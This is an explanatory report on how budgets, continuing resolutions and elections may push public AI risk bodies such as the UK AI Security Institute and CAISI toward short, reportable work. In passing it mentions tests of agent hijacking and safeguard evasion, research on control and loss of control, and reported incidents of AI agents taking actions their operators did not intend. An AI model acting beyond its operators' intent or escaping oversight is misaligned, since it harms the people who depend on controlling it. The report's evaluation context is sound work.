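# How budget and electoral cycles shape the time horizon of public AI risk work

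## Public AI risk bodies and the question of their time horizon

An AI risk body is a public organisation that tests, studies or sets standards for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The British body, originally the AI Safety Institute, became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American body, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By July 2026 the international network of such bodies had ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

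Governments renew the budgets of public AI risk bodies every year or every few years, and the ministers who direct these bodies change with elections and new leaders. Some of the harms that the bodies study could arrive well after the next budget, and some of the research that might prevent those harms could take longer than a parliamentary term. This raises the question of whether budget and electoral cycles lead the bodies to focus on harms that are near and easy to report, at the expense of work whose benefits come later.

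### What the bodies do and who pays for them

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as small technical units inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and little else. None had regulatory powers, so they needed a company's agreement to get access to its models and could not keep a model off the market. Araujo and colleagues thought government status probably helped the institutes get access, since a company that refused might face tougher rules later.

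Testing is central to the work. An evaluator gives an AI model a set of tasks and records how far it gets. AISI's early tests examined whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on its own in ways that humans would struggle to control, and whether users could trick it into ignoring its safeguards. CAISI does similar work from inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST (2026) described one test in which CAISI staff built a replica of an office software suite and had language models generate thousands of realistic files for it. The staff then measured how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) working in the replica.

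CAISI and AISI also do less visible work alongside testing. CAISI drafts guidelines for other evaluators, chairs a taskforce through which defence, energy, health and intelligence agencies pool their expertise, and runs quick assessments of new Chinese models. AISI gives grants to outside researchers and runs its own research programme in areas such as cyber misuse, alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how to oversee systems that do not). It also advises government. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer in April, that AISI's role is to build an evidence base on AI risks that can inform government decisions. AISI sometimes advises the prime minister directly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

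Taxpayers fund most of this work, usually through a parent department. The sums in 2024 were modest and uneven. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, $10 million for 2024/25 for the American one and C$50 million for the Canadian one, but could not find a figure for Japan or France. British funding has since grown a great deal. By mid-2026 the British institute, AISI, reported £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

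Private companies help fund AISI's grants to outside researchers. Its main grant fund, the Alignment Project, supports work on alignment and control, and its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that OpenAI, a developer of leading models, contributed £5.6 million of a total of about £27 million, or about a fifth. The fund is separate from the budget that pays for AISI's own testing.

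### Three meanings of "time horizon"

The time horizon of a piece of work is how far ahead its funders and researchers expect its payoff, or the harm it addresses, to lie. Discussions of public bodies tend to run three different quantities together under the phrase:

- the harm date, meaning when the harm would occur;
- the payoff date, meaning when the research would produce something that people can use;
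- the funding length, meaning how long the money lasts before someone must decide whether to renew it.

They can differ by years, and much confusion follows from treating a short value of one as proof of a short value of another.

Sorting a body's projects by topic alone will not reveal its time horizon, because the expected date of a harm can change. People often use "near-term" for modest harms such as fraud, and "long-term" for catastrophic ones such as loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, still placed loss of control among "potential future risks", in a speech that the House of Lords Library quotes. Thirteen months later AISI's letter to Burnham dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. According to The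 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also judged, while stressing how unsure it was, that AI systems might outpace people's ability to supervise them if nothing changed. The harm was as grave in 2025 as in 2026, but its expected date had moved. A project on loss of control might therefore have counted as long-term work when it began and as near-term work before it ended, with no change in what the researchers did each day.

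Safety research can pay off long after the harm it is meant to prevent. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists the Alignment Project's agenda roughly from the most theoretical questions to the most empirical. Theoretical work of this kind can take years to produce a method that a developer could apply, while the systems it concerns may arrive much sooner. A funder who expects harm soon therefore has a reason to start slow research immediately, but also a reason to drop it, because it would finish too late. A funder who drops it favours shorter-term work for a reason unrelated to budgets or elections.

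A research problem can also outlast the arrangement that funds it, as the Alignment Project shows. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the fund in July 2025 at £15 million, and by February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries. The work may take years to produce useful results, but the funding runs on a much shorter cycle. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grant-holders are paid monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and assessors look for "clear, tangible outputs" in each proposal. AISI at first expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it did expect to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so the change is not evidence of its motives. Long-term funding can also support work with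 a short time horizon. AISI had money until 2030 from early on, and spent part of it on testing models shortly before release, which produces results that are useful within weeks.

Work is long-horizon if its funders expect results after the current budget period or term of office, regardless of how distant the harm is.

### The drift hypothesis

A reportable harm is one that staff can count or demonstrate within a single reporting period. Examples include the share of hijacking attempts that succeed against an AI agent and the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete unaided, which AISI has tracked for some time. The chance that some future system will conceal its aims from its overseers is much harder to put in an annual report. Reportable harms can still be serious. A successful cyberattack on a hospital network, for example, may kill people.

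A public AI risk body drifts when funding or political cycles, rather than new evidence about risk, move its work towards near-term, reportable harms. The hypothesis that such bodies drift can be tested in principle by comparing two bodies with the same remit, staff and evidence. One must win its funding again next year, under ministers who may be gone by then, while the other has ten years of funding and a head whom no minister can easily dismiss. If the hypothesis is right, the first body will put a larger share of its people, money and computing time into work on near-term, reportable harms, and that share will rise as a budget decision or an election approaches. No such matched pair exists, so the evidence has to come from changes within one body over time and from rough comparisons between unlike bodies.

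Several findings would support the hypothesis. Work might shift soon after a budget settlement or a change of minister, with no new test result or incident in between. Long projects might stop when a funding period ends, while short ones continue into the next. Internal papers might show, or former staff might say, that a body chose a topic because of its next funding bid. Bodies with longer settlements might shift less in response to the same news than bodies with shorter ones.

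The case for drift would be weaker if long-horizon work kept its share through a tight budget or a change of prime minister, or if securely funded bodies moved just as far towards the near term as insecure ones. It would also be weaker if a shift came soon after a surprising test result and well away from any budget date.

The extra £120 million for AISI is evidence against any version of the hypothesis in which short cycles leave these bodies short of money. It does not settle the question of drift, which concerns how a body divides its effort, because a budget can double while the long-horizon part of it shrinks. The government presented the package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", a phrase broad enough to cover work of almost any time horizon.

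Cyber work poses a similar difficulty. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can finish unaided was doubling every eight months, but that its February 2026 estimate, which included newer models, was under five months. If AISI moved staff to cyber testing after that, the move alone would not show whether it was responding correctly to its own results or choosing a subject that makes a good chart for the next funding bid.

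AISI's letter of November 2026 fits the hypothesis less well, at least in its simple form. AISI had every incentive to show countable achievements, but it told a prime minister that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would suffice for much more capable systems. However, AISI had come to see this danger as close, so the letter is weak evidence of how much effort it would give to a harm it expected in 2040.

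Evaluators also have a professional reason to favour short horizons. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises those with limited resources to settle first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The advice is sensible, and a body that followed it would lean towards questions that someone can act on soon, whatever its budget.

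There are two main alternatives to drift as an explanation. Elected governments may openly choose new priorities, as Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did for the renamed AISI in a 2025 letter that he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. Or the bodies may be responding to new evidence. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) gave Parliament evidence of this kind in September, describing fast-rising cyber capabilities and incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended.

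Open choice and drift are hard to tell apart, because an election may bring in the ministers who make the choice. A workable test is whether they announced the change and defended it on its merits. The statement on AISI's new role that the UK Parliament published meets at least the first condition, and it refers to both "the security risks of today" and "the risks of tomorrow". An unannounced change that happened because only short projects fitted the funding period would be drift.

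### Bodies created by statute and bodies created by ministers

How easily a new government can redirect a body depends partly on how the body was created. When a legislature creates a body by statute (a law it has passed), the statute establishes the body and its duties, and often the method of appointing its head. A government that wants to close the body or change its purpose must normally find time for a new bill, defend it in public and win the vote. A minister can set up an administrative body inside a department without a new law, using the department's existing powers and money, and the same minister or the next one can rename it, narrow its remit, merge it or close it by announcement.

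The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an administrative body. The government announced its predecessor, a taskforce on large AI models, in April 2023 and had turned it into an institute by November, probably faster than it could have passed a bill. AISI still describes itself as a unit that can "operate like a startup" within government. But a minister could also dismantle it quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that AISI has no legislative basis, that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months for political rather than technical reasons, and that nothing would replace it if it lost political support. The paper considers it a partial safeguard that AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Others could keep using Inspect if AISI closed, but they would not inherit its authority to act on the results.

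The British government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, as Radmore noted in *Government responds on governance of AI*. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

A public AI body's legal existence is separate from its legal powers. Parliament could make AISI permanent but leave it dependent on companies' goodwill, or it could give another regulator the right to demand access to models without changing AISI. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than the first institutes had because it enforces the AI Act as well as testing models.

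A statute also has limits as a protection for long-horizon work. It fixes duties that suited the year the legislature passed it, and these may become outdated quickly in a field where the expected date of a harm can move by years within a few months. It also seldom guarantees funding, so a legislature can leave a body's founding law unchanged and still give it too little money to do its job.

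## How budget cycles favour short projects

A research manager at a public AI risk body may plan a six-year project, but the body seldom has secure funding for all six years. An American manager usually has money for the current year, and a British one for the rest of a three- or four-year budget settlement. In a policy brief for the United Nations, Maharjan (2026) described a mismatch between foresight work, which explores a range of possible futures, and public administration, which runs on annual budgets and short electoral cycles. Maharjan did not measure how this mismatch affects research. Managers choose projects partly based on what they can promise staff, universities and contractors at each stage of the budget process.

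### The American budget year

The US federal financial year starts on 1 October. Months earlier, the president sends Congress a budget request, much of which Congress may ignore. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the administration asked for about $833 million for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, for the 2026 financial year, and Congress granted about $1.85 billion. The administration then asked for about $800 million for 2027, less than half what Congress had just granted. At the request stage, a manager can plan for a large budget and a small one, but cannot promise anyone a job or a grant.

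An authorising law permits a programme, describes its purpose and often caps its funding, but it provides no money. A manager whose programme is authorised for five years can tell recruits that the work has a legal basis for that long, but can't promise them five years of pay. Congress can also fund a programme that lacks a current authorisation, as it did for some programmes in the 1977 financial year.

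Congress funds most federal agencies through 12 regular appropriations acts a year, and a manager can hire, sign contracts and award grants once the relevant act is law. Some accounts, including those for defence research, stay open for longer than a year. But the later instalments of a multi-year grant usually depend on later appropriations, so a manager can promise a university funding for the first year but can't guarantee it for the third. Congress also rarely passes all the acts on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) records that it has done so for only four financial years since 1977, most recently for 1997.

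When the acts are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) explains that an agency normally receives last year's budget multiplied by the fraction of the year that the resolution covers. The current resolution runs for 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December 2026, so a programme that had $10 million last year would get about $2 million. Unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly, the agency may not use the money to start activities that Congress did not fund the year before or award grants that would limit Congress's final decision. A manager can therefore promise existing staff that their work will continue until the resolution expires, but cannot promise that a new programme will begin or say how large the year's budget will be.

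Since 2013 agencies have spent an average of 43 per cent of the financial year under these temporary rules, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures*. Congress funded the whole government this way for the entire 2025 financial year. Smith (2026) reported on 1 September, in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, that the House had approved the current resolution when none of the 12 appropriations acts for 2027 had cleared Congress. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, published on 30 November, Trapnell (2026) quoted a senator on the appropriations committee who expected another resolution lasting until February or March.

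If a continuing resolution expires and Congress passes nothing to replace it, a funding gap opens. The Antideficiency Act then bars agencies from committing money, with exceptions for such things as protecting human life. In the resulting shutdown, agencies furlough most staff whose work isn't covered by an exception. There have been 23 funding gaps since 1977, and about half lasted three days or less, but the 2026 financial year had three. One lasted 42 days and affected the whole government, one lasted 3 days and affected activities under six of the appropriations acts, and one lasted 75 days at the Department of Homeland Security. Congress has generally paid furloughed staff afterwards, but during a gap managers can't tell them when they will return to work.

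### The British spending review

The British government can commit money for longer because the Treasury's spending reviews set each department's budget for several years at once. The review of June 2025 covered day-to-day spending until March 2029 and investment, which includes most research funding, until March 2030. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, put the research and development package for the period at £86 billion. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, received £38.6 billion of it.

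With a settlement in place, a manager can offer a three-year contract with some confidence. However, the settlement covers the department as a whole, and ministers can move money between its programmes without passing a law, so a unit like AISI depends on its parent department's decisions as well as the Treasury's. A manager generally needs the Treasury's consent to sign a large contract that runs past the end of the settlement.

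The chancellor (the finance minister) also revises taxes at each yearly Budget, and can reopen the spending totals then. Parliament votes departments their money one year at a time, but a government with a majority can expect to win that vote, and an advance vote covers the opening months of the year, so Britain has no equivalent of a US-style shutdown. A manager can promise that salaries will arrive in April, but not that the programme's share of the department's budget will survive the next Budget unchanged. The settlement also covers fewer future years as it runs down, so a six-year project that starts in its last year is hardly more secure than an American one.

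### A model of renewal risk

Renewal risk is the chance that funding or a mandate will not continue at the next decision point. It can push even a manager who cares only about results towards short projects. In a simple model, a project already has money for its first stage, needs *n* further renewals, and is worth nothing unless it finishes. Each renewal succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, so the project's chance of finishing is *q*^*n*.

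The manager could instead choose a short project that is certain to finish within money already granted. If the long project would be worth *L* when complete and the short one *S*, the long project has the higher expected value only if:

*q*^*n* × *L* > *S*, or equivalently *L*/*S* > 1/*q*^*n*

A six-year project with annual funding and its first year's money secured needs five renewals. If each has an 85 per cent chance of success, the chance of finishing is 0.85^5, or about 0.44. The long project is therefore the better choice only if it is worth more than about 2.25 times as much as the short one. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

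| Chance that each renewal succeeds | 1 renewal needed | 3 renewals needed | 5 renewals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 2.92 | 5.95 |

The 85 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real body. The true figure may be high for an agency but much lower for one project inside it, because a director may absorb a small cut by cancelling a few projects outright. The threshold depends heavily on this figure. At 95 per cent, the penalty on long projects is modest, and a good one would often overcome it.

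Fewer renewals would also lower the threshold. If funding came in three-year blocks, the same six-year project would need one renewal instead of five, and at an 85 per cent chance of renewal the threshold would fall from 2.25 to 1.18. This probably overstates the advantage of longer blocks, because more can change in three years than in one, so the single renewal may be riskier.

The model penalises projects that take a long time to produce results, regardless of when the harm they address would occur. A six-month study of a danger expected in 2040 needs no renewal and incurs no penalty, while a six-year effort to secure hospital networks against today's attacks incurs the full penalty. Renewal risk alone would therefore push a body towards short projects, but the drift hypothesis also predicts a move towards near-term harms. That move would need some further cause, such as a funder who renews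 work that is easy to see.

The assumption that an unfinished project is worth nothing is too harsh for most research. A team that loses its funding in year four may leave behind software, data and trained people. If a cancelled project keeps 30 per cent of its full value on average, the threshold in the worked example drops from 2.25 to about 1.64. Managers can raise that share by dividing a long project into parts that are useful separately. This works better for a programme of evaluations than for a mathematical proof, because two-thirds of a proof may be of little use.

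Renewals also depend on one another. Suppose that 85 per cent of programmes have lasting political support and pass every renewal, while the rest have none and fail at the first. At the outset, each renewal still has an 85 per cent chance of passing, but the chance of finishing is now also 85 per cent, so the threshold is only 1.18. Real programmes probably fall between this case and one where renewals are independent. A programme that has survived two budgets has shown that it has political backing, though a new government may not support it.

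Managers can influence *q*, too. A manager might, for example, spend a fifth of a team's effort on quick demonstrations for ministers and thereby raise the chance of each renewal from 85 to 95 per cent. If this reduces the long project's value by a fifth, its expected value rises from 44 to about 62 per cent of the original full value. Even a manager devoted entirely to long-horizon work would make this trade. An outsider who saw the demonstrations might conclude that the body had lost interest in long-term work, although they were helping to keep that work funded. The body does drift towards short-term work if the demonstrations' share of effort keeps growing until little is left for the project they were meant to protect.

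### Late budgets and expiring money

The model covers cancellation but not delay, which is the more common problem in the US. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied how continuing resolutions affect them. For *Defense Budget* (2026), GAO surveyed 74 programmes that develop or buy military equipment, and 36 reported schedule effects, such as late contracts or deliveries. The sample was not random, so the result cannot be generalised to the whole Department of Defense. Much of the evidence also comes from officials' own accounts, and officials who want full budgets on time have a reason to stress the damage.

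The same audit's analysis of spending records from 2013 to 2023 provides firmer evidence. In years when temporary funding lasted more than three months, the Defense Department committed money more slowly at first and faster later. The pattern was especially clear in procurement and in research, development and testing. Officials on the F-35 fighter programme estimated that their financial managers spent 20 per cent of their time adjusting the budget to the constraints of continuing resolutions.

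Civilian agencies seem to have coped better. GAO's *Federal Budget*, a 2022 audit, examined three agencies and programmes that had operated for years under continuing resolutions. Officials at the Department of Agriculture said that hiring could slow or pause, which affected their longer-term staffing plans, but all three maintained services without major disruption. Earlier, in *Budget Issues* (2018), GAO had told Congress of delays and repeated work in contracts, grants and hiring. None of these audits measured whether agencies chose shorter projects as a result. Even the basic effects of continuing resolutions are hard to measure. In July 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the department develop a method for tracking them, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

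A continuing resolution favours existing work over new work, regardless of how long the work takes. A ten-year programme in its fourth year can carry on at last year's rate, while a three-month programme on a newly discovered danger may have to wait. Because AI changes so fast, the ban on new starts could slow a shift towards near-term harms. The pressure towards short projects comes later, when the full budget arrives. A team that learns its budget in March has little more than six months to commit any money that expires in September, and will probably look for work it can contract quickly.

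Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, used federal procurement data to test whether expiring budgets affect what the US government buys. They found that spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week therefore accounts for almost 9 per cent of annual procurement spending, compared with about 2 per cent if spending were even. The information technology projects that agencies bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings, which suggests that agencies were not simply holding money back for emergencies and then buying things they needed.

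The study is good evidence that expiry dates on funds can lead to worse purchases. It is weaker evidence about time horizons, because it covered procurement rather than the choice of research topics, and a poor project may be long or short. It does suggest one way long-horizon research could lose out, since an agency can buy computing equipment in the last week of September far more easily than it can recruit a team of mathematicians.

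### What the 2025 shutdown did to research

The shutdown that began in October 2025 interrupted research projects of every length. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) cites estimates that agencies furloughed about 670,000 or more employees. Congress later paid them in full, but most of the lost working hours were never made up. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently reduce output by $11 billion, which is small relative to the American economy.

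*Science Agencies Face Backlogs Following Record-long Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) reports that science agencies furloughed most of their staff and stopped sending new grant money to universities during the shutdown. After it ended, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, told employees that it could not recover the lost time and would not run everything it had planned for the year. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that the NSF would have to reschedule more than 300 grant-review meetings. The administration also tried to use the shutdown to cut staff permanently, issuing hundreds of redundancy notices at the Department of Energy, the US Geological Survey and elsewhere. The courts blocked the notices, and the law that reopened the government cancelled them.

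A six-week stoppage takes up half of a 12-week project but only 2 per cent of a six-year one, so short projects lose a larger share of their time. Long projects, however, face uncertainty about renewal. Zhang interviewed Luke Oeding, a researcher at Auburn University whose next instalment was due on or after 1 October. Oeding's team did not know whether the money would come, could not commit to paying graduate students the following summer, and wondered whether to plan a different project. This is only one case, but the renewal risk affected a researcher's plans before any funder had refused anything.

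A stoppage can also permanently damage work that depends on regular measurement. Government statisticians did not conduct the October household survey, so the American unemployment rate for that month remains unknown. An AI risk body that tracked a capability or a type of incident every month would have the same problem. Its staff could not go back and observe what they had missed, although they could rerun some tests on old models if the developer still offered those models.

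There is little official evidence on how the 2025 shutdown affected research. In September 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Past Government Shutdowns* (2026) listed GAO audits of the 2013 and 2018–19 shutdowns but none of the 2025 one. The audit of the 2013 shutdown found a similar backlog at the National Institutes of Health, which had to reschedule the review of more than 13,700 grant applications, according to ExecutiveGov. The audit also found that the Department of Energy's contract work on environmental clean-up generally continued because it had multi-year funding, although stop-work orders affected more than 1,700 contractor employees.

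### The case for short cycles

Frequent renewal lets funders stop failing projects early. Suppose a six-year project costs £1 million a year and is plainly hopeless after the second year. An annual review can save the remaining £4 million. Some cancellations are therefore correct, although the renewal model counts them all as waste. If reviewers mostly stopped projects that would have produced nothing, few results would be lost at a low renewal rate, and the money could go to better projects.

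Annual funding also keeps spending under the control of elected representatives. Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law appropriates it, and the yearly appropriations acts let Congress change a programme's terms or refuse to fund it. This control can protect research as well as threaten it. In January 2026, Congress used the annual process to reject most of the cuts the president had sought at NIST and the NSF.

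The pace of AI is another reason to make funding decisions regularly, so that funders can move money when the evidence changes. A government that fixed a six-year research plan in 2023 would have made that decision long before AISI judged that recursive self-improvement had come much closer. A body that could never be redirected might spend years on a problem that developers had already solved or that no longer mattered.

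Short budget cycles do not always drive out long-term research. The NSF has supported basic science for decades on annual appropriations and received $8.75 billion for 2026. In Britain, Kendall's letter set aside more than £14 billion of UKRI's settlement for curiosity-driven research, more than for government priorities (£8 billion) or for new and growing companies (£7 billion), while noting that the benefits can take decades to appear. But these large, established funders have thousands of grants and can lose some without abandoning a whole field, so they are better protected than a small AI unit with a handful of long projects.

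The case for frequent review also depends on reviewers being able to recognise failure. They can do this fairly easily for testing work, where a team either has or has not produced reliable results by the end of the year. Theoretical alignment research is much harder to judge. After two years, a promising project and a hopeless one may both have no finished results, and a reviewer who must decide then could easily cancel the wrong one.

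## How elections and changes of leader redirect public bodies

Elections can redirect a public body because politicians facing a vote may favour work that voters will notice before then, and new leaders may rearrange what their predecessors built. Managers know years ahead when a budget settlement will end, but a change of leader can come with little warning and, in Britain, without an election.

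### Spending before a vote

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus modeled a government that cares only about re-election. Voters in the model judge the government on past unemployment and inflation, and they remember the start of its term poorly. The government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect.

Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simplified version with two periods and an election at the end of the second. People expect inflation in each period to match the period before. If inflation turns out higher than that, output exceeds its normal level by γ times the difference. The government would like output to be α above normal. Voters' dislike of falling short of that target has weight *l*, their dislike of inflation has weight *m*, and they forget the first period at rate ρ. The government wins most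 support by changing inflation as follows:

- early in the term, by α/γ − (2 + ρ)*m*/(2*l*γ²)
- before the election, by α/γ − *m*/(2*l*γ²)

Suppose that γ and *l* are 1, *m* and α are 2, and ρ is 0.5. Inflation then falls by half a point early in the term, which leaves output below normal. Before the vote, it rises by a full point, which lifts output above normal. The swing is larger when voters forget faster.

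Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, drew two predictions from the original model. The first is that governments will fight inflation early in their terms and stimulate the economy as an election approaches. The second is that, because voters look backwards, the political system as a whole will have a short time horizon and end up with high inflation. Early tests of the theory gave mixed results. Its obvious weakness is that voters must be fooled in the same way at every election, since the government gains nothing if they anticipate the stimulus.

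*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1987; final version 1990) explains pre-election budget shifts without assuming that voters are gullible. In its model, voters want a competent government, meaning one that provides more services from the same taxes, but they learn how competent it is only after a delay. Before an election, the government therefore cuts taxes and shifts spending towards highly visible items, at the expense of investment whose results appear later. A competent government can do this more easily than an incompetent one, so the visible spending is a credible signal of competence. For an AI risk body, the equivalent would be a minister who prefers a striking demonstration to theoretical research because voters can see the demonstration now.

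Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, pooled 1,198 estimates from 88 studies of these cycles to gauge their size. He converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely a budget item moves with elections after allowing for other factors. Spending rose around elections, but the average correlation was only about 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1. Squaring that figure shows that election timing explains about 0.25% of the variation in spending left unexplained by other factors. The average correlation for the budget balance was stronger, at −0.11, meaning that deficits tended to grow around elections.

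The same analysis gives little support to the idea that politicians favour visible items. Grants from central to local government rose most clearly, by more than twice the overall effect. Capital projects, day-to-day spending, and health and education showed no reliable change. By contrast, *Electoral effects on the composition of public spending and revenue* (Morozumi, Veiga and Veiga, 2014), which used data on up to 107 countries, found that governments raised day-to-day spending rather than capital spending before elections, but only in some political environments.

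Selective reporting may have inflated even the small average effect. Mandon and Cazals (2019) examined 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation. An earlier version of their work (Cazals and Mandon, 2016) had found that leaders manipulate budgets moderately, but less than the literature suggests. Philips also found publication bias, but a small cycle remained after correcting for it.

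Cycles also tend to be weaker in richer, more transparent and more democratic countries, which include most of those with AI risk bodies. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect large pre-election swings in these bodies' total funding. It is less informative about how the bodies divide their money, because the studies cover whole budgets or broad categories of spending. They could not show, for example, a minister moving £5 million from theory to demonstrations within one small unit.

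### What voters reward: disaster relief and preparedness

In preparing for natural disasters, as in long-horizon safety work, the government pays now to reduce a harm that may come after it has left office. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward such spending. They combined county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending in each county over the three years before each vote. They counted payments such as compensation for lost crops as relief, and projects such as flood defences as preparedness.

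The regressions compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings that affected every county in the same year. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the previous vote of the president's party. This is stronger than comparing counties that received much aid with counties that received little, but the government did not distribute aid at random. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly received more relief, which is one reason to control for past votes.

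Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's share of the vote there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Using national totals, Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in relief, about $122 million over an election cycle, won the party some 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

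Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 in that cycle for each extra dollar spent. The benefits continue in later cycles, but they shrink because flood defences wear out and later savings are worth less in today's money. With wear of 6 per cent a year and an interest rate of 4 per cent, the total came to about $15 for each dollar spent.

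The $15 figure is uncertain. The standard error on the damage estimate implies a single-cycle saving of roughly $1.60 to $13, which exceeds the cost even at the low end, and the long-run total would vary in proportion. The figure is also an average over past projects, so if officials had already funded the most urgent ones, the next dollar would have saved less.

Voters' response to disaster spending depended on who received the money. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Whether they would reward preparedness that benefited individuals directly is unclear, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending took that form. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and even preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term won none. The results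 therefore do not support reading "myopic" in the paper's title to mean that voters care only about what happened recently.

The study helps explain why governments might spend too little on preventing harm of any kind, but it does not show that they will prefer near-term prevention to long-term prevention. Testing whether today's AI models can assist a cyberattack addresses a near-term harm, but it does not give voters money directly. The results therefore suggest that a government would gain few votes from funding either these tests or theoretical alignment research.

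Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the claim that voters do not value prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and preferred hypothetical candidates who supported it. Because survey answers commit people to nothing, the researchers also examined real ballot measures on disaster prevention, which passed as often as other measures.

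Both sets of findings could be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. People hear about relief because the disaster is already in the news, but few notice a new flood wall. Gilens and colleagues also cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If so, politicians underinvest partly because they misjudge the public, and a body that explained its preventive work well might win more support than ministers expect.

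### How new leaders change the bodies they inherit

In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. George W. Bush's administration cancelled it in February 2001, within six weeks of taking office. Healy and Malhotra note that an earthquake struck the Seattle area the same day, and that the programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage.

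An American president can often redirect federal agencies without Congress by issuing an executive order, which is a written instruction to them. An order cannot override a statute or provide new money, but it can change how agencies use their existing discretion and funds. A president can issue one in a day, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025.

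A new US president fills about 4,000 federal posts, and roughly 1,300 of them need the Senate's approval, which can take months. In the meantime, an acting head can keep existing work going but may hesitate to start a five-year programme that a permanent successor could cancel. In Britain, the prime minister appoints ministers within days. Most civil servants stay in their jobs, which preserves expertise, but they must carry out the new ministers' priorities.

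Ministers can rename a body easily, and the new name indicates which parts of its remit they value, but staff may carry on with much the same work. A renaming is therefore weak evidence that the body's work has shifted unless its budget, staffing or projects also change.

The largest British reorganisations are machinery-of-government changes, in which a prime minister creates, merges or abolishes whole departments. These changes usually don't require a bill, because most statutes give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. Where a law names a particular minister, the government can transfer the power by order. The motive is often political. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), a report from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that long-term arrangements were seldom the main reason for such changes, which also let prime ministers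 reorder the cabinet, reward allies and signal new priorities to voters.

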